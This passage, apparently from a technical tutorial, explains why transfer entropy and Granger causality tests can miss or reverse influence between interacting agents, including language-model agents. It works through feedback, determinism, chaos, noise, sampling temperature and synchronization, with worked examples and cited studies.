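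An analyst can check for anticipation by keeping the source's history fixed and lengthening the target's one step at a time. Longer histories increase the bias, so each estimate needs its own surrogates. If the excess over the surrogates disappears, the source may have provided only information already in the target's past. Feedback can cause the same drop even when the influence is real, because the target's past then contains information about the source.

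A target can also anticipate its source, so the best-fitting lag may be shorter than the time a message took to arrive. In a simulation by Sun and Bollt, the target responds partly to the source's value one step later, which it can calculate because the source follows a fixed rule. That later value then accounts for all the influence, and the earlier value that actually reached the target adds nothing further.

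Language-model agents are well placed to anticipate their partners because they often reread the whole conversation before replying. One agent might infer its partner's next position from a remark the partner made 30 messages earlier, and state it first. A table of counts cannot cover 30 steps of history, but the analyst can train a separate model to forecast the partner's next position from the partner's own messages alone, then add that forecast to the partner's history. If the first agent's messages no longer improve the prediction, that agent was probably only anticipating. The forecast should use the full text where possible, because a coarse label may omit the detail that the first agent noticed.

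## When feedback hides influence from the tests

When two agents respond to each other, including more of the target's history in the test can hide real influence as well as remove false signs of it. Whether this happens depends less on the feedback itself than on how much each agent adds that could not be predicted from its partner's history.

### An upper limit on transfer entropy

Let y′ be the target's next value, y its own history and x the source's recorded past. Transfer entropy is a form of mutual information, so swapping the roles of y′ and x gives a second way to write it:

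T(X→Y) = H(y′ | y) − H(y′ | y, x)

T(X→Y) = H(x | y) − H(x | y, y′)

The entropy of moves, labels and other discrete records is never negative. Transfer entropy therefore can't exceed the first term on either line:

T(X→Y) ≤ H(y′ | y) and T(X→Y) ≤ H(x | y)

The first limit holds because the source can't remove more uncertainty about the target than there is. The second makes separability precise. H(x | y) is the uncertainty about the source's past that remains once the target's history is known. If it is zero, the target's history already determines the source's past, so separability fails completely and the transfer entropy is zero, however strongly the source affects the target.

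Transfer entropy can be above zero only if the remainder, H(x | y), is above zero, but that may not be enough, because the target also has to respond to the remainder. If a source agent opens each message with a random greeting that the target ignores, the greetings keep H(x | y) above zero but add nothing to the transfer entropy.

Separability can hold even when an analyst can recover the source's old moves from the target's history, because that history may not reveal the source's latest move, which is often the only one that matters. Suppose the source tosses a fair coin each round and the target always copies the result one round later. The target's history then reveals every toss except the latest, which the target is about to copy, so the transfer entropy is one bit.

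### Two agents that copy each other

The simplest case in which the tests fail completely is a pair of variables that copy each other's previous value, which Yuan and Shou use as an example of a missed influence. Suppose agents X and Y each choose between two moves. Each starts with a random move and then always plays the other's last one.

Suppose an analyst pools many such runs and predicts Y's next move using only Y's last move as history. Y's next move is X's last move, which Y's last move gives no information about. Adding X's log therefore removes 1 bit of uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. If the analyst uses Y's last two moves, the transfer entropy is zero, because X's last move was a copy of the move Y made the round before. The same is true from Y to X. Within a single run, each agent either repeats one move or alternates between two, so one step of history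 is enough to hide the influence.

Now suppose that each copy fails with probability e, and the agent plays the opposite move instead. Y's next move will differ from its own move two rounds earlier if exactly one of the two copies in between failed, which has probability 2e(1−e). Someone who can also see X's log has only one possible failure to worry about. With h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the transfer entropy in each direction is:

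T = h(2e(1−e)) − h(e)

The middle column below shows how much flipping the partner's last move would change the probability that an agent cooperates:

| Chance that a copy fails | Effect of flipping the partner's move | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percentage points | 0 bits |
| 0.001 | 99.8 | 0.009 bits |
| 0.01 | 98 | 0.060 bits |
| 0.12 | 76 | 0.214 bits |
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.100 bits |
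| 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |

The transfer entropy rises as the agents get worse at copying, up to a failure rate of about 12%. A pair that fails to copy 12% of the time has 3.6 times the transfer entropy of a pair that fails 1% of the time, even though its agents influence each other less.

The failures are innovations, meaning moves that the other agent's history does not predict. When X fails to copy Y, Y usually then follows X's unpredicted move, and only these rounds provide evidence that X influences Y. At a failure rate of 1%, the uncertainty about X's last move given Y's history is h(0.01), or 0.081 bits, so the transfer entropy from X to Y cannot exceed this. In a log of 100 rounds, each agent would fail about once, so the whole result would depend on one or two events.

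### Why feedback alone is harmless

Feedback does no damage when both agents keep producing something new. Consider two agents whose moves are numbers:

X(t) = aY(t−1) + u(t)

Y(t) = bX(t−1) + v(t)

Here u and v are independent white noise. Putting the second rule into the first shows what X's own history can predict:

X(t) = abX(t−2) + av(t−1) + u(t)

X's history supplies the first term. It contains nothing about v(t−1), because Y's latest noise has not reached X yet. The restricted model therefore has a residual variance of a² var(v) + var(u), while the full model, which includes Y's last value, leaves only var(u). Geweke's measure is:

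F(Y→X) = ln(1 + a² var(v) / var(u))

F for the forward path does not depend on b, the strength of the return path, as long as ab lies between −1 and 1 so that the series are stationary. With a = 0.5 and equal noise, F is 0.223, as in the earlier example where influence ran one way.

The variance of v can change F substantially. If v's standard deviation is a tenth of u's, F falls to 0.0025, even though raising Y by one unit still raises the next X by half a unit. The analyst then needs about 3,140 observations instead of 35 for an 80% chance of detecting the influence.

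If b is also 0.5, the two agents respond to each other equally strongly. But F from X to Y is ln(1 + 0.25 × 100), or 3.26, about 1,300 times the value in the other direction, so an analyst would conclude that X leads. F here measures the new noise that each agent passes on, and Y produces very little of its own. X's history accounts for 96% of the variance in Y, so most of what Y sends to X originally came from X.

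This could easily happen in a team of language-model agents. Suppose a reviewer rejects any code that arrives without tests, and the coder always adds tests after a rejection. The reviewer controls what the coder does next. But in the coder's own log, every submission without tests is followed by one with tests, so the reviewer's messages don't improve predictions of the coder's next submission, and the transfer entropy from reviewer to coder is zero. If the reviewer also enforced a security rule that it had just looked up, its rejections would contain an innovation and the test could detect their influence.

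### How one history can contain another

In a deterministic system, neither agent adds anything new once the run has started. Sugihara and colleagues use a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981 to argue that separability generally fails in such systems.

The theorem concerns a system whose state moves over a smooth, bounded surface of d dimensions, while an observer records only one quantity, such as one agent's behaviour. According to Butler and colleagues, 2d + 1 successive values of almost any such quantity are enough to reconstruct the full state. Yuan and Shou give the example of an ant crawling over a doughnut while someone records only its distance from where it started. Many positions are the same distance from the start, but a short history of distances will usually fit only one position. The doughnut's surface has two dimensions, so five readings are enough.

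If X influences Y, X belongs to the system that produces Y, so enough of Y's history should reveal X's state. Sugihara and colleagues therefore object that removing X's series from Granger's test does not remove the information about X, because Y's series still contains it.

A pair of equations that Butler and colleagues use makes this concrete. Each agent follows a version of the logistic map, a simple model of population growth that can behave chaotically. X influences Y, but Y has no influence on X:

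X(t) = 3.9 X(t−1) [1 − X(t−1)]

Y(t) = 3.7 Y(t−1) [1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2 X(t−1)]

Start with X = 0.5 and Y = 0.4. The next Y is 3.7 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) = 0.74. An analyst who has seen only the two Y values can run the second equation backwards:

X = [1 − 0.4 − 0.74 / (3.7 × 0.4)] / 0.2 = (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 0.5

This is exactly the value of X that the analyst could not see. The first equation then gives the next X as 0.975, and the second gives the third value of Y as 0.178. Two values of Y therefore predict the third perfectly, so X's log cannot improve the prediction. Even an ideal test, with the right model and perfect data, would miss the influence of X on Y.

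The words "almost any" in the theorem allow for exceptions. Yuan and Shou point out that in the Lorenz system, a well-known set of three chaotic equations, the first variable can't be worked out from the history of the third. Changing the signs of the first two variables together leaves the third unchanged, so their signs can't be recovered from its history. But the third variable depends on the first two only through their product, which stays the same when both signs change, so the missing sign, like the random greetings, would not help with prediction.

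Takens' theorem doesn't apply directly to agents that choose between a few moves or write text, because their states don't move over a smooth surface. The copying pair and the reviewer show that separability can fail even when the theorem doesn't apply.

### Whether the test also reverses the direction

Butler and colleagues predict a second error for the logistic pair. Because Y's history reveals X, they expect the test to report that Y Granger-causes X, even though the influence runs from X to Y.

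This does not follow from the tutorial's own earlier definition. The test checks whether adding Y improves a prediction made from X's own past. Here, X's past already gives the next value exactly (3.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.975), so no improvement is possible. In terms of the two limits above, T(Y→X) is zero because H(x′ | x) is zero. *Causality Networks* (Chattopadhyay, 2014) makes the general point that no Granger cause can be found for a series that its own past fully determines.

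The false result occurs only when the model of X is poor. A linear regression is a poor model here because the rule for X sends both 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.624 but sends 0.5 to 0.975, and no straight line can fit all three points. Y's history may then make up for part of the model's error, so an analyst who runs the standard linear test on such data can get the false result. A better model of X would remove that error, but the test would still fail to detect X's influence on Y.

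Simulations support this reading. In *Against the Flow of Time with Multi-Output Models*, Jakubík, Phuong and colleagues (2023) studied three chaotic pairs in which X influenced Y but not the reverse. They trained small neural networks on 10,000 points to predict each series from three past values, with and without the other series. The networks predicted both X and Y from their own pasts with a mean squared error below 0.0001, and adding the other series did not improve the predictions. A Granger-type test would therefore detect no influence in either direction. However, estimating X from Y worked almost perfectly, while estimating Y from X gave errors of about 0.02, and cross mapping is based on this difference.

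### What rounding and noise restore

The argument from determinism assumes perfect records. Rounding a chaotic series restores innovations, and with them the influence that an exact record hides.

Suppose X follows the fully chaotic logistic map, X(t) = 4X(t−1)[1 − X(t−1)], and Y copies X's previous value. Y then obeys the same rule as X, so if the values are recorded exactly, Y's last value predicts its next one perfectly and the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero.

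If the log records only whether each value was above or below one half, the series this map produces has the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses. Y's recorded past doesn't help predict its next symbol, but X's last symbol determines it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit per step. From Y to X it is zero, as it should be. The 1 bit matches the map's largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.69 nats per step, at which each step reveals one more binary digit of the starting value.

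The transfer entropy drops to zero only when the record is exact. If the log cut every value off after three decimals, the transfer entropy would still be 1 bit per step with a long enough history. But a table with a thousand ranges for each agent would need far more data than any log holds, so the coarse record is easier to use.

Coarse records can also mislead if the two agents' logs differ in detail. Suppose the analyst still records X as high or low, but sorts Y into eight equally common ranges. For this map, knowing a value's range is equivalent to knowing whether that value and the next two are high or low. Y's latest value is X's previous value, so its range reveals X's next symbol, which X's own coarse record could not predict. The test therefore finds 1 bit from Y to X, but nothing from X to Y, because X's coarse record adds nothing to Y's detailed one. The follower now looks like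 the leader, although only the log has changed. An analyst who stores one agent's full messages and another's yes-or-no decisions could make the same mistake.

Ordinary noise also restores innovations, and any fresh noise that X passes on to Y gives the test something to detect if the record is long and accurate enough. Sugihara and colleagues extend their objection to somewhat noisy deterministic systems, but the two-way linear formula suggests that this is a matter of degree. In *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series*, Suzuki, Yamamichi and colleagues (2026) agree that transfer entropy vanishes when the target's past contains complete information about the target. They add that many real series have both random and deterministic parts, and that noise can blur the difference between Granger causality and cross mapping.

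Noise in the record has the opposite effect from noise in the agents. Yuan and Shou simulated two species in which the first influenced the second, and ran a linear Granger test 1,000 times at each combination of noise levels. Without noise, the software rejected the data as unsuitable. As measurement errors grew, the random variation in the populations often had to grow too for the test to be correct. The largest amount of either kind of noise disrupted the test. For AI agents that choose between a few moves, the log is usually exact, so this problem rarely arises. If another model assigns the labels, its mistakes are measurement errors, and they could easily outnumber the innovations of two agents that follow each other closely.

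### Running the log backwards

A cause comes before its effect, so the source and the target should swap roles when an analyst reverses the log. They do in the simplest linear case, where X is white noise and Y(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + noise. Each Y in the reversed log comes one step before the X that influenced it, and F is 0.223 from Y to X and zero from X to Y.

Most linear systems don't reverse so cleanly. *Causality in Reversed Time Series* (Kořenek and Hlinka, 2021) proves that when one linear series with one step of memory influences another and not the reverse, the coefficients of the reversed series never mirror the originals exactly. If the source's values persist from one step to the next, the reversed series generally show influence in both directions. Simulations in *Granger Causality on Forward and Reversed Time Series* (Chvosteková, Jakubík and Krakovská, 2021) showed the same pattern.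 The standard test found a clean reversal only when the influence was weak enough relative to the noise in the two series.

Some analysts nevertheless use reversal as a safeguard, and accept a direction only if it changes when they run the log backwards. Chvosteková and colleagues note that the usual version of this procedure looks only at the difference between the two directions, so it can't be used to detect feedback. This makes it a poor choice for agents in conversation, since they can influence each other.

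Paluš, Krakovská and colleagues (2018), in *Causality, Dynamical Systems and the Arrow of Time*, applied several causality measures to simulated pairs of chaotic systems and found violations of the principle that the cause precedes the effect. The inferred direction of influence stayed the same when time was reversed. They argue that such violations come from the formal analysis and can't occur in nature, because of how irreversible processes produce entropy.

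An example from Jakubík and colleagues helps explain the result. It uses two coupled Hénon maps, which are chaotic and can run in either direction. Y's values determine X's whether the analyst reads the log forwards or backwards, so a method that looks for this relation will report that X drives Y both times. Granger-type tests have nothing to detect in either case, because each series is perfectly predictable from itself.

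The logistic map can't be reversed uniquely, because two different values lead to the same next value. When Y followed a logistic map, reversing the log therefore created the uncertainty about Y that the Granger-type test needs. Predicting the reversed series from itself gave an error of 0.018, and adding X reduced this to 0.013, so the test detected an influence of X on Y that it had missed in the original log.

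Jakubík and colleagues treat the uncertainty about which of the two earlier values occurred as a technical problem. They solve it with a network that makes two guesses, and they score only the closer one. The error fell below 0.0001 and the apparent influence disappeared. But choosing the closer guess requires knowing the true value, so the score leaves out the uncertainty, which transfer entropy would count.

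A more promising use of reversal is to find out what kind of influence is present. In a short account of the study, Paluš (2018) contrasts El Niño's effect on distant weather, which resembles a delayed linear signal, with breathing's effect on heart rhythm, which resembles an interaction between nonlinear oscillators. The practical lesson for an analyst of AI agents is narrower, namely that a direction that stays the same when the log runs backwards is not by itself a reason to reject the link.

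### Letting the noise shrink to nothing

The formula for the two-way linear pair depends only on the ratio of the two noise variances. If both agents become a thousand times less noisy, F from Y to X is still 0.223. At zero noise, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

In *Granger Causality Maps for Langevin Systems*, Barnett, Wahl and colleagues (2025) use this property to extend Granger causality to deterministic systems. A Langevin system's state changes according to a fixed rule plus continuous random disturbances. At each possible state, they replace the rule with its best linear approximation and calculate how much influence passes per unit of time. The resulting map shows in which states one part of the system influences another strongly or weakly.

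Multiplying all the noise by the same number leaves the map unchanged. The noise can therefore shrink towards zero while the relative sizes of the noise terms stay in the calculation, as what the paper calls a "ghost of noise". Averaging the map over the states that the deterministic system visits gives one value for each directed pair of variables. In the Lorenz system, the third variable does not appear in the equation for the first, and the value from third to first was zero. The values for the other five pairs were above zero. A standard test on exact data should have trouble finding any of these influences.

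Earlier versions of the method left the map blank wherever small disturbances grow, which happens in many places in chaotic systems. The new formula fills in those areas.

Under this method, the deterministic case does contain influence, and an analyst can calculate it after deciding how much hypothetical noise each part receives. The result depends on that choice. In the linear pair, F is 0.223 with equal noise and 0.0025 when the standard deviations have a ratio of ten to one. The analyst can't tell from a noiseless log which ratio is right.

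The calculation also requires the system's equations, which nobody has for a language model's side of a conversation. Methods exist for estimating such equations from data, but the paper does not use them. Its form of Langevin equation cannot represent delays between parts of the system. It is also unknown whether the averaged value agrees with transfer entropy for nonlinear systems.

As noise decreases, failures become rarer and most rounds in the copying pair contain no innovation, so its transfer entropy falls to zero along with the failure rate. In the linear pair, by contrast, every round contains some noise, however small, and a perfect record would show it. Agents with a few discrete moves are closer to the copying pair, so small fluctuations may not reveal an influence between them.

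### Checking what a null result means

An analyst can use the log alone to check how low the limit H(x | y) is, by trying to predict the source's latest move from the target's history. If the predictions are accurate, the test had little or nothing to detect, so a null result is uninformative.

The move to predict is the source's most recent move that the test would use. The target's history must stop before its reply to that move, because the reply would reveal the move, as it does when the target copies. For language-model agents, the history must contain only the target's outputs, because the prediction would succeed every time if it could use the target's context.

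The analyst should fit the prediction on part of the data and score it on the rest by its average surprise in bits. With enough held-out data, this score will not fall below H(x | y), because no model can do better than the true probabilities. If the test uses one step of source history, the score is therefore an upper limit on the transfer entropy, apart from sampling error. The analyst can compare this limit with the weakest influence the test could have detected.

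When the copying pair has a failure rate of 1%, a good model predicts X's last move from Y's history with an average surprise of 0.081 bits, so the transfer entropy can't be higher than that. By the chi-square approximation, a test on 100 rounds with two steps of own history needs a transfer entropy of about 0.086 bits for an 80% chance of detection. Even the highest possible value is too small, so a null result is almost no evidence against influence. With 1,000 rounds the test needs only about 0.009 bits, and a null result would count against an influence of this kind, although the approximation is rough when failures are so rare.

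For continuous values, entropy can be negative and the limit in bits no longer holds. A reasonable substitute is the share of the source's variance that the target's history explains. In the two-way linear pair with both weights at 0.5, X's history explains 25% of the variance in Y when the noise is equal, and 96% when the standard deviation of Y's noise is a tenth of that of X's. In the second case, the test will probably miss Y's influence unless the record is very long.

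A successful prediction does not show that the source influences the target, because the target may be driving the source without being influenced by it, or both may be following the same prompt. The null result could then be correct, but the test could not have detected an influence if there had been one. To settle the question, the analyst needs a method that does not depend on separability, such as cross mapping where its conditions hold, or an intervention on the source's messages.

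If the prediction fails, the null result is stronger evidence against influence. But the model may have been too simple to find the pattern, as a linear regression would be for the logistic pair, or the unpredictable part of the source may be something the target ignores, like the random greetings. It helps to run the check on the feature of the source that the target would plausibly respond to, such as the source's decision or instruction, rather than on the whole message.

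## Judging whether AI agents are noisy, chaotic or synchronized

The tests depend on innovations, so an analyst has to find out whether a given pair of agents supplies them. Noisy agents always do, but chaotic agents do only when the record is inexact. Synchronized agents produce the same series, so nothing in the data distinguishes the source from the target. Whether agents are noisy, chaotic or synchronized depends largely on how they choose their outputs.

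### Sampled and greedy text

Most language-model agents *sample* their text, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The *temperature* T sets how random the draws are, by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, so the draw contains 0.47 bits of uncertainty. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and the draw contains 0.095 bits. At 0.1, the second token practically never appears. But a draw between two equally likely tokens still contains a full bit at any temperature above zero, so an agent at a low temperature produces its innovations mostly when the leading tokens have similar probabilities.

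At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. Two greedy agents should produce no innovations after the start. If each can send only ten different messages and reacts only to the latest exchange, the pair has at most 100 states, so it must start repeating itself within 100 rounds. From then on, the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, as it is for two agents that copy each other perfectly.

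Setting the temperature to zero does not always make AI agents deterministic. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reports nearly deterministic behaviour in pairs of models at temperature zero, with identical trajectories across 100 simulations. But *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that runs still differed at temperature zero, and that two models varied more between runs at that setting than at some higher temperatures.

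One reason is that a GPU adds numbers in an order that can depend on which other requests it is processing, and each order rounds slightly differently. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the same 256 school maths problems in batches of 16 and of 8, and 2.3% of the answers changed under ordinary greedy decoding. Such differences arise outside the conversation and carry forward into later messages, so they count as innovations. Agents that run on a commercial service at temperature zero may therefore still give the tests something to detect, though perhaps only rarely.

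### Committees that replay exactly

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) removed the rounding differences too. They ran committees of five greedy agents on a single GPU with every setting fixed, and repeated runs were identical. Each committee discussed a policy question with three options for 20 rounds. When the researchers reworded or reformatted the question without changing its meaning, the committees' average preferences moved apart over the rounds and often led to a different recommendation.

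To measure this, Shimao and colleagues calculated D(t), the average distance between runs in round t, and fitted a line to its logarithm from round 3 to round 20. The slope roughly corresponds to the largest Lyapunov exponent. On a commercial service at temperature zero, with the wording unchanged, the slope in one scenario was 0.022 for five copies of GPT-4.1-mini without assigned roles and 0.095 for a mixture of models. At these rates, the distance grows over the 17 rounds by a factor of about 1.5 for the identical models and five for the mixture. Slow, steady drift could also produce the smaller slope, and they do not claim to have proved chaos in the strict sense.

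The complete log of an exactly repeatable committee contains no innovations after the start. A log of only the agents' stances may contain some, because it omits wording that can determine later stances.

How sensitive the agents seem also depends on what the analyst records. In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly altered a model's internal state as it chose a token. Where the two leading tokens were nearly tied, 604 of 5,120 alterations changed the text within the next ten tokens. Where one token led clearly, none of 2,560 did. They then followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording stayed different in all 15, but preferences or decisions changed in only four. Because they had selected these cases, the proportion is not an estimate of how often a change in wording changes preferences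 or decisions. In the other 11 runs, a series of message embeddings would have looked unstable while a series of decisions looked steady.

### Whether divergence separates chaos from sampling noise

A single model can show the same sensitivity. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, had a small reasoning model write out its chain of thought with greedy decoding, then repeated the run after a tiny change to the numbers that represent the prompt. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first, and the change was visible only inside the model, where it sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated.

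Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent because the distance jumps instead of growing smoothly, so they count the tokens before the first difference. With greedy decoding, any difference must come from the change they made or from rounding, so sampling noise cannot explain their result. But the measure would not separate chaos from noise in agents that sample. If two sampled runs have a 2% chance of drawing different tokens at each step, they will agree for about 50 tokens on average before diverging, even without chaos.

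Jaca and colleagues mainly tested the effect of sampling on a different measure, the *correlation dimension*, which estimates how many dimensions a trajectory effectively fills. At a temperature of 0.6, the pattern they had found in the model's last layer broke down. This shows that sampling affects the dimension estimate, but it does not give analysts a threshold for classifying an unfamiliar log.

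### Feeding a model its own predictions

Jones studied a system in which a Lyapunov exponent can be measured properly. Ordinary generation chooses one token and discards the probabilities of the rest. Some recent reasoning methods instead feed back a *soft token*, the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Jones gave a model a fixed prompt followed by one soft token, calculated the next soft token, replaced the old one with it, and repeated this thousands of times. The loop contains no random draws, and temperature only determines how strongly the average favours the most probable tokens.

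Whether a small difference grows depends on the derivative of one step:

DF = (1/T) × Σ × J

J describes how much the network's final internal state responds to a change in its input. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities, and it is large when several dissimilar tokens compete. Chaos appeared at intermediate temperatures. At very high temperatures, 1/T is so small that every difference shrinks. At very low temperatures, one token usually has nearly all the probability, so Σ almost vanishes and the loop approaches greedy decoding.

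To measure the exponent, Jones started a second copy of the loop a millionth away from the first and recorded how fast the two separated, resetting the distance after every step. A loop counted as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the states did not repeat. Chaos appeared in three model families, in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven of the 14 dense models tested on regular grids became chaotic when only the temperature was changed. In others, Jones also added a fixed vector to the network's internal state, a technique called *steering*. In one scan of a steered 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 20.8% of the settings were chaotic, but in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model Jones confirmed chaos at only six of 1,024 settings. These shares depend heavily on which settings a scan covers, so they don't indicate how common chaos is in practice.

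Jones then ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the smallest model twice, changing only how the GPU grouped them into batches. The most probable tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. Chaotic loops amplify the small rounding differences that batching causes, while periodic loops shrink them. At an exponent of 0.1 per step, a difference of one part in 10¹⁶ grows to 1% after about 320 steps.

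This contrast requires high numerical precision. In bfloat16, a much coarser number format, almost all the loops separated within two steps, including the periodic ones. So when agents run at low precision, separation after a change of batch doesn't show that they are chaotic.

A loop can also be chaotic without this showing in the text. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic loops, and in 65 of them the most probable token followed an exactly repeating cycle for all 2,000 steps. Only the token probabilities varied. A log of the text would contain no innovations, so with enough history both tests would return zero, even if another agent were influencing those probabilities.

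### When two loops lock together

In another experiment, Jones connected two copies of the loop, A and B. After each step, each copy received a mixture of its own soft token and the other's, with F standing for one step of the loop and c for the share that comes from the partner:

A′ = (1 − c) F(A) + c F(B)

B′ = (1 − c) F(B) + c F(A)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives A′ − B′ = (1 − 2c) [F(A) − F(B)]. The loop stretches a small difference by a factor of e^λ per step on average, where λ is its largest Lyapunov exponent, and the mixing multiplies it by 1 − 2c. The two effects cancel when 1 − 2c = e^(−λ), so the threshold is:

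c* = ½ (1 − e^(−λ))

Jones measured an exponent of 0.093 in one chaotic loop, which gives a threshold of ½ (1 − 0.911), or about 0.044. At couplings between this threshold and one half, a small difference between the two copies shrinks on average. The copies can therefore synchronize even when each takes slightly less than 5% of its input from the other.

Once A and B are identical, the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, although they are still influencing each other. Jones tested only symmetric coupling, but the same calculation works when B receives a share c of A's output and A receives nothing from B. The mixing then multiplies the difference between A and B by 1 − c, which puts the threshold for synchronization at c = 1 − e^(−λ), or 0.089 in this example. A leads in this case, but after the two synchronize their logs are identical, so an analyst can't tell from the logs which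 agent is the leader.

The growth rate of the difference stayed within 0.051 per step of the prediction in all three loops that Jones coupled. Where the pairs actually locked was less predictable:

| Largest exponent of one loop | Predicted threshold | Locked in 3,000 steps | Locked in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 0.046 | between 0.04 and 0.05 | between 0.045 and 0.05 |
| 0.196 | 0.089 | between 0.15 and 0.16 | between 0.12 and 0.15 |
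| 0.437 | 0.177 | between 0.22 and 0.23 | not by 0.19, the highest tested |

These pairs started close together, and Jones counted them as locked if their relative difference stayed below 10⁻⁸ for the last 500 steps. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the most chaotic pair locked between 0.18 and 0.19 in the longer runs. The threshold describes a typical trajectory, but a chaotic system also passes near unusual trajectories where differences grow faster. That may be why one pair above its threshold repeatedly switched between almost perfect agreement and a visible difference. Someone analyzing such a pair would find influence in some stretches of the log and none in others, even though the coupling never changed.

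Below the threshold, many pairs stopped being chaotic and settled into a joint cycle of 6 to 12 steps, in which the copies wrote different or staggered texts. Staggered texts could easily mislead an analyst, because one copy seems to say everything first even though the two influence each other equally. An analyst who tests with a short history may conclude that this copy leads, and one who uses a long enough history will find no influence at all.

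Jones says that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system. Sampled agents receive fresh randomness at every token, which would keep breaking this kind of exact synchronization. The experiment applies most directly to systems that exchange continuous values, and it shows that a small amount of coupling can be enough to erase the direction of influence.

### Two agents with a known direction

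*Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (Li, Huo and Johnson, 2026) used sampled text and controlled whether each agent could read the other's messages. The experiment ran two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for 200 rounds at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.10. Each prompt contained three of the agent's own earlier messages. If the agent could read its partner's messages, the prompt also included up to three of the partner's last five messages. A program labelled each round F if the agent failed to produce usable text, D if the output fit a particular category, and O for any other output. The main paper leaves the definition of D to its supplement, so the labels are best read as a record of whether behaviour changed, not what the agents were doing.

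The table gives agent 1's share of D rounds minus agent 2's, averaged over ten runs:

| Who listens | Temperature 0.01 | Temperature 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.005 | −0.008 |
| Only agent 2 | −0.239 | −0.162 |
| Only agent 1 | +0.175 | +0.163 |

Whichever agent listened produced more D. At the lower temperature, its share of D was about 0.25, compared with about 0.04 for an agent that was alone or only sending. When both agents listened, both had high shares, so the difference between them was again close to zero. A recording from a third copy of the model produced about the same difference as a live sender (0.221 against 0.207, averaged over the two directions), but giving the listener more of its own history produced a difference of only 0.029.

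The sender almost never produced D itself, so the listener was not imitating it. A test for agents becoming more alike would therefore have missed this influence. A transfer entropy test on the labels might also miss it. At the lower temperature, the sender failed to produce usable text in more than 60% of rounds and tended to stay in one state for long periods. If its label never changed, the transfer entropy from sender to listener would be zero, even though the sender's messages had changed the listener's behaviour throughout. Comparing runs with and without the connection detects this kind of influence, because it works even if the sender never varies within a run.

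Li and colleagues did not run a Granger test or estimate transfer entropy, and neither did Jones or Shimao and colleagues. The design Li and colleagues used would suit a comparison well, because it includes a known direction of influence, its reversal and an unconnected control. Papadopoulos and Psannis came closest to a check with a known answer by inserting copied moves into the records of reinforcement learners. None of these experiments shows how often the tests find the right direction of influence between language models that talk to each other.

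### Learners that chase each other

Learning agents in a game can become chaotic even if the game is very simple. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed this in 2002 with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties slightly favour one player. With a tie bonus of 0.25, the row player's payoffs are:

| Row player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 | −1 | 1 |
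| Paper | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The column player receives the same amounts with the opposite sign. Each player has a *mix*, its probabilities of choosing each of the three moves. Under a standard learning rule called *replicator dynamics*, a move's probability grows in proportion to how far its expected payoff exceeds the player's average.

Suppose the column player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The row player's expected payoffs are then 0.125 for rock, 0.3125 for paper and −0.1875 for scissors, so it shifts towards paper. This makes scissors more attractive to the column player, which in turn makes rock more attractive to the row player, and so on. Without a tie bonus, the players' mixes of moves cycle regularly around the equilibrium. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023)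 recounts that with any nonzero bonus, some starting points lead to chaos.

Each player influences the other here, but transfer entropy computed from an exact record of their mixes would not detect it. The rates at which the row player's mix changes show that paper currently earns 0.1875 more than rock and 0.5 more than scissors. Those differences arise only if the column player's mix is half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. The row player's own history therefore completely determines its opponent's mix, so separability fails and the transfer entropy from the column player to the row player is zero.

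A log of real learners usually records the moves they played rather than the probabilities with which they chose them. Replicator dynamics assume that chance averages out between updates, but a learner that updates after every round also reacts to the randomness in its opponent's moves. This randomness is an innovation, meaning that it can't be predicted from the past, and the test can detect the learner's reaction to it if the learning steps are large enough. An agent that learns very slowly responds so little to each move that detecting its reaction may require an extremely long log.

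Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learners in games with random payoffs and many possible moves. Some settled on fixed mixes of moves, others cycled and others became chaotic. The range of settings in which learning reliably settles shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. Settled learners are also a problem for the tests, because once the mixes stop changing, the moves are independent draws and show no sign of influence, even though either player would respond if the other changed its mix.

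It may not be possible to tell from the log alone which case applies. The 2016 version of the same paper notes that chaos and regular cycles can be hard to tell apart without very long simulations. Scores are no better a guide. According to *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, players in the chaotic game of Sato and colleagues earn their optimal payoffs on average, but other learning rules produce chaos that leaves players worse off.

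### Finding the regime by rerunning the agents

An analyst who can rerun the agents is much more likely to identify the regime. The simplest check is to run them several times from the same starting state, with sampling switched off and the batch size fixed. If the logs are identical, the system is deterministic and any innovations in normal use come from sampling. If the logs differ, an unrecorded factor is affecting the system, such as rounding or a change by the provider.

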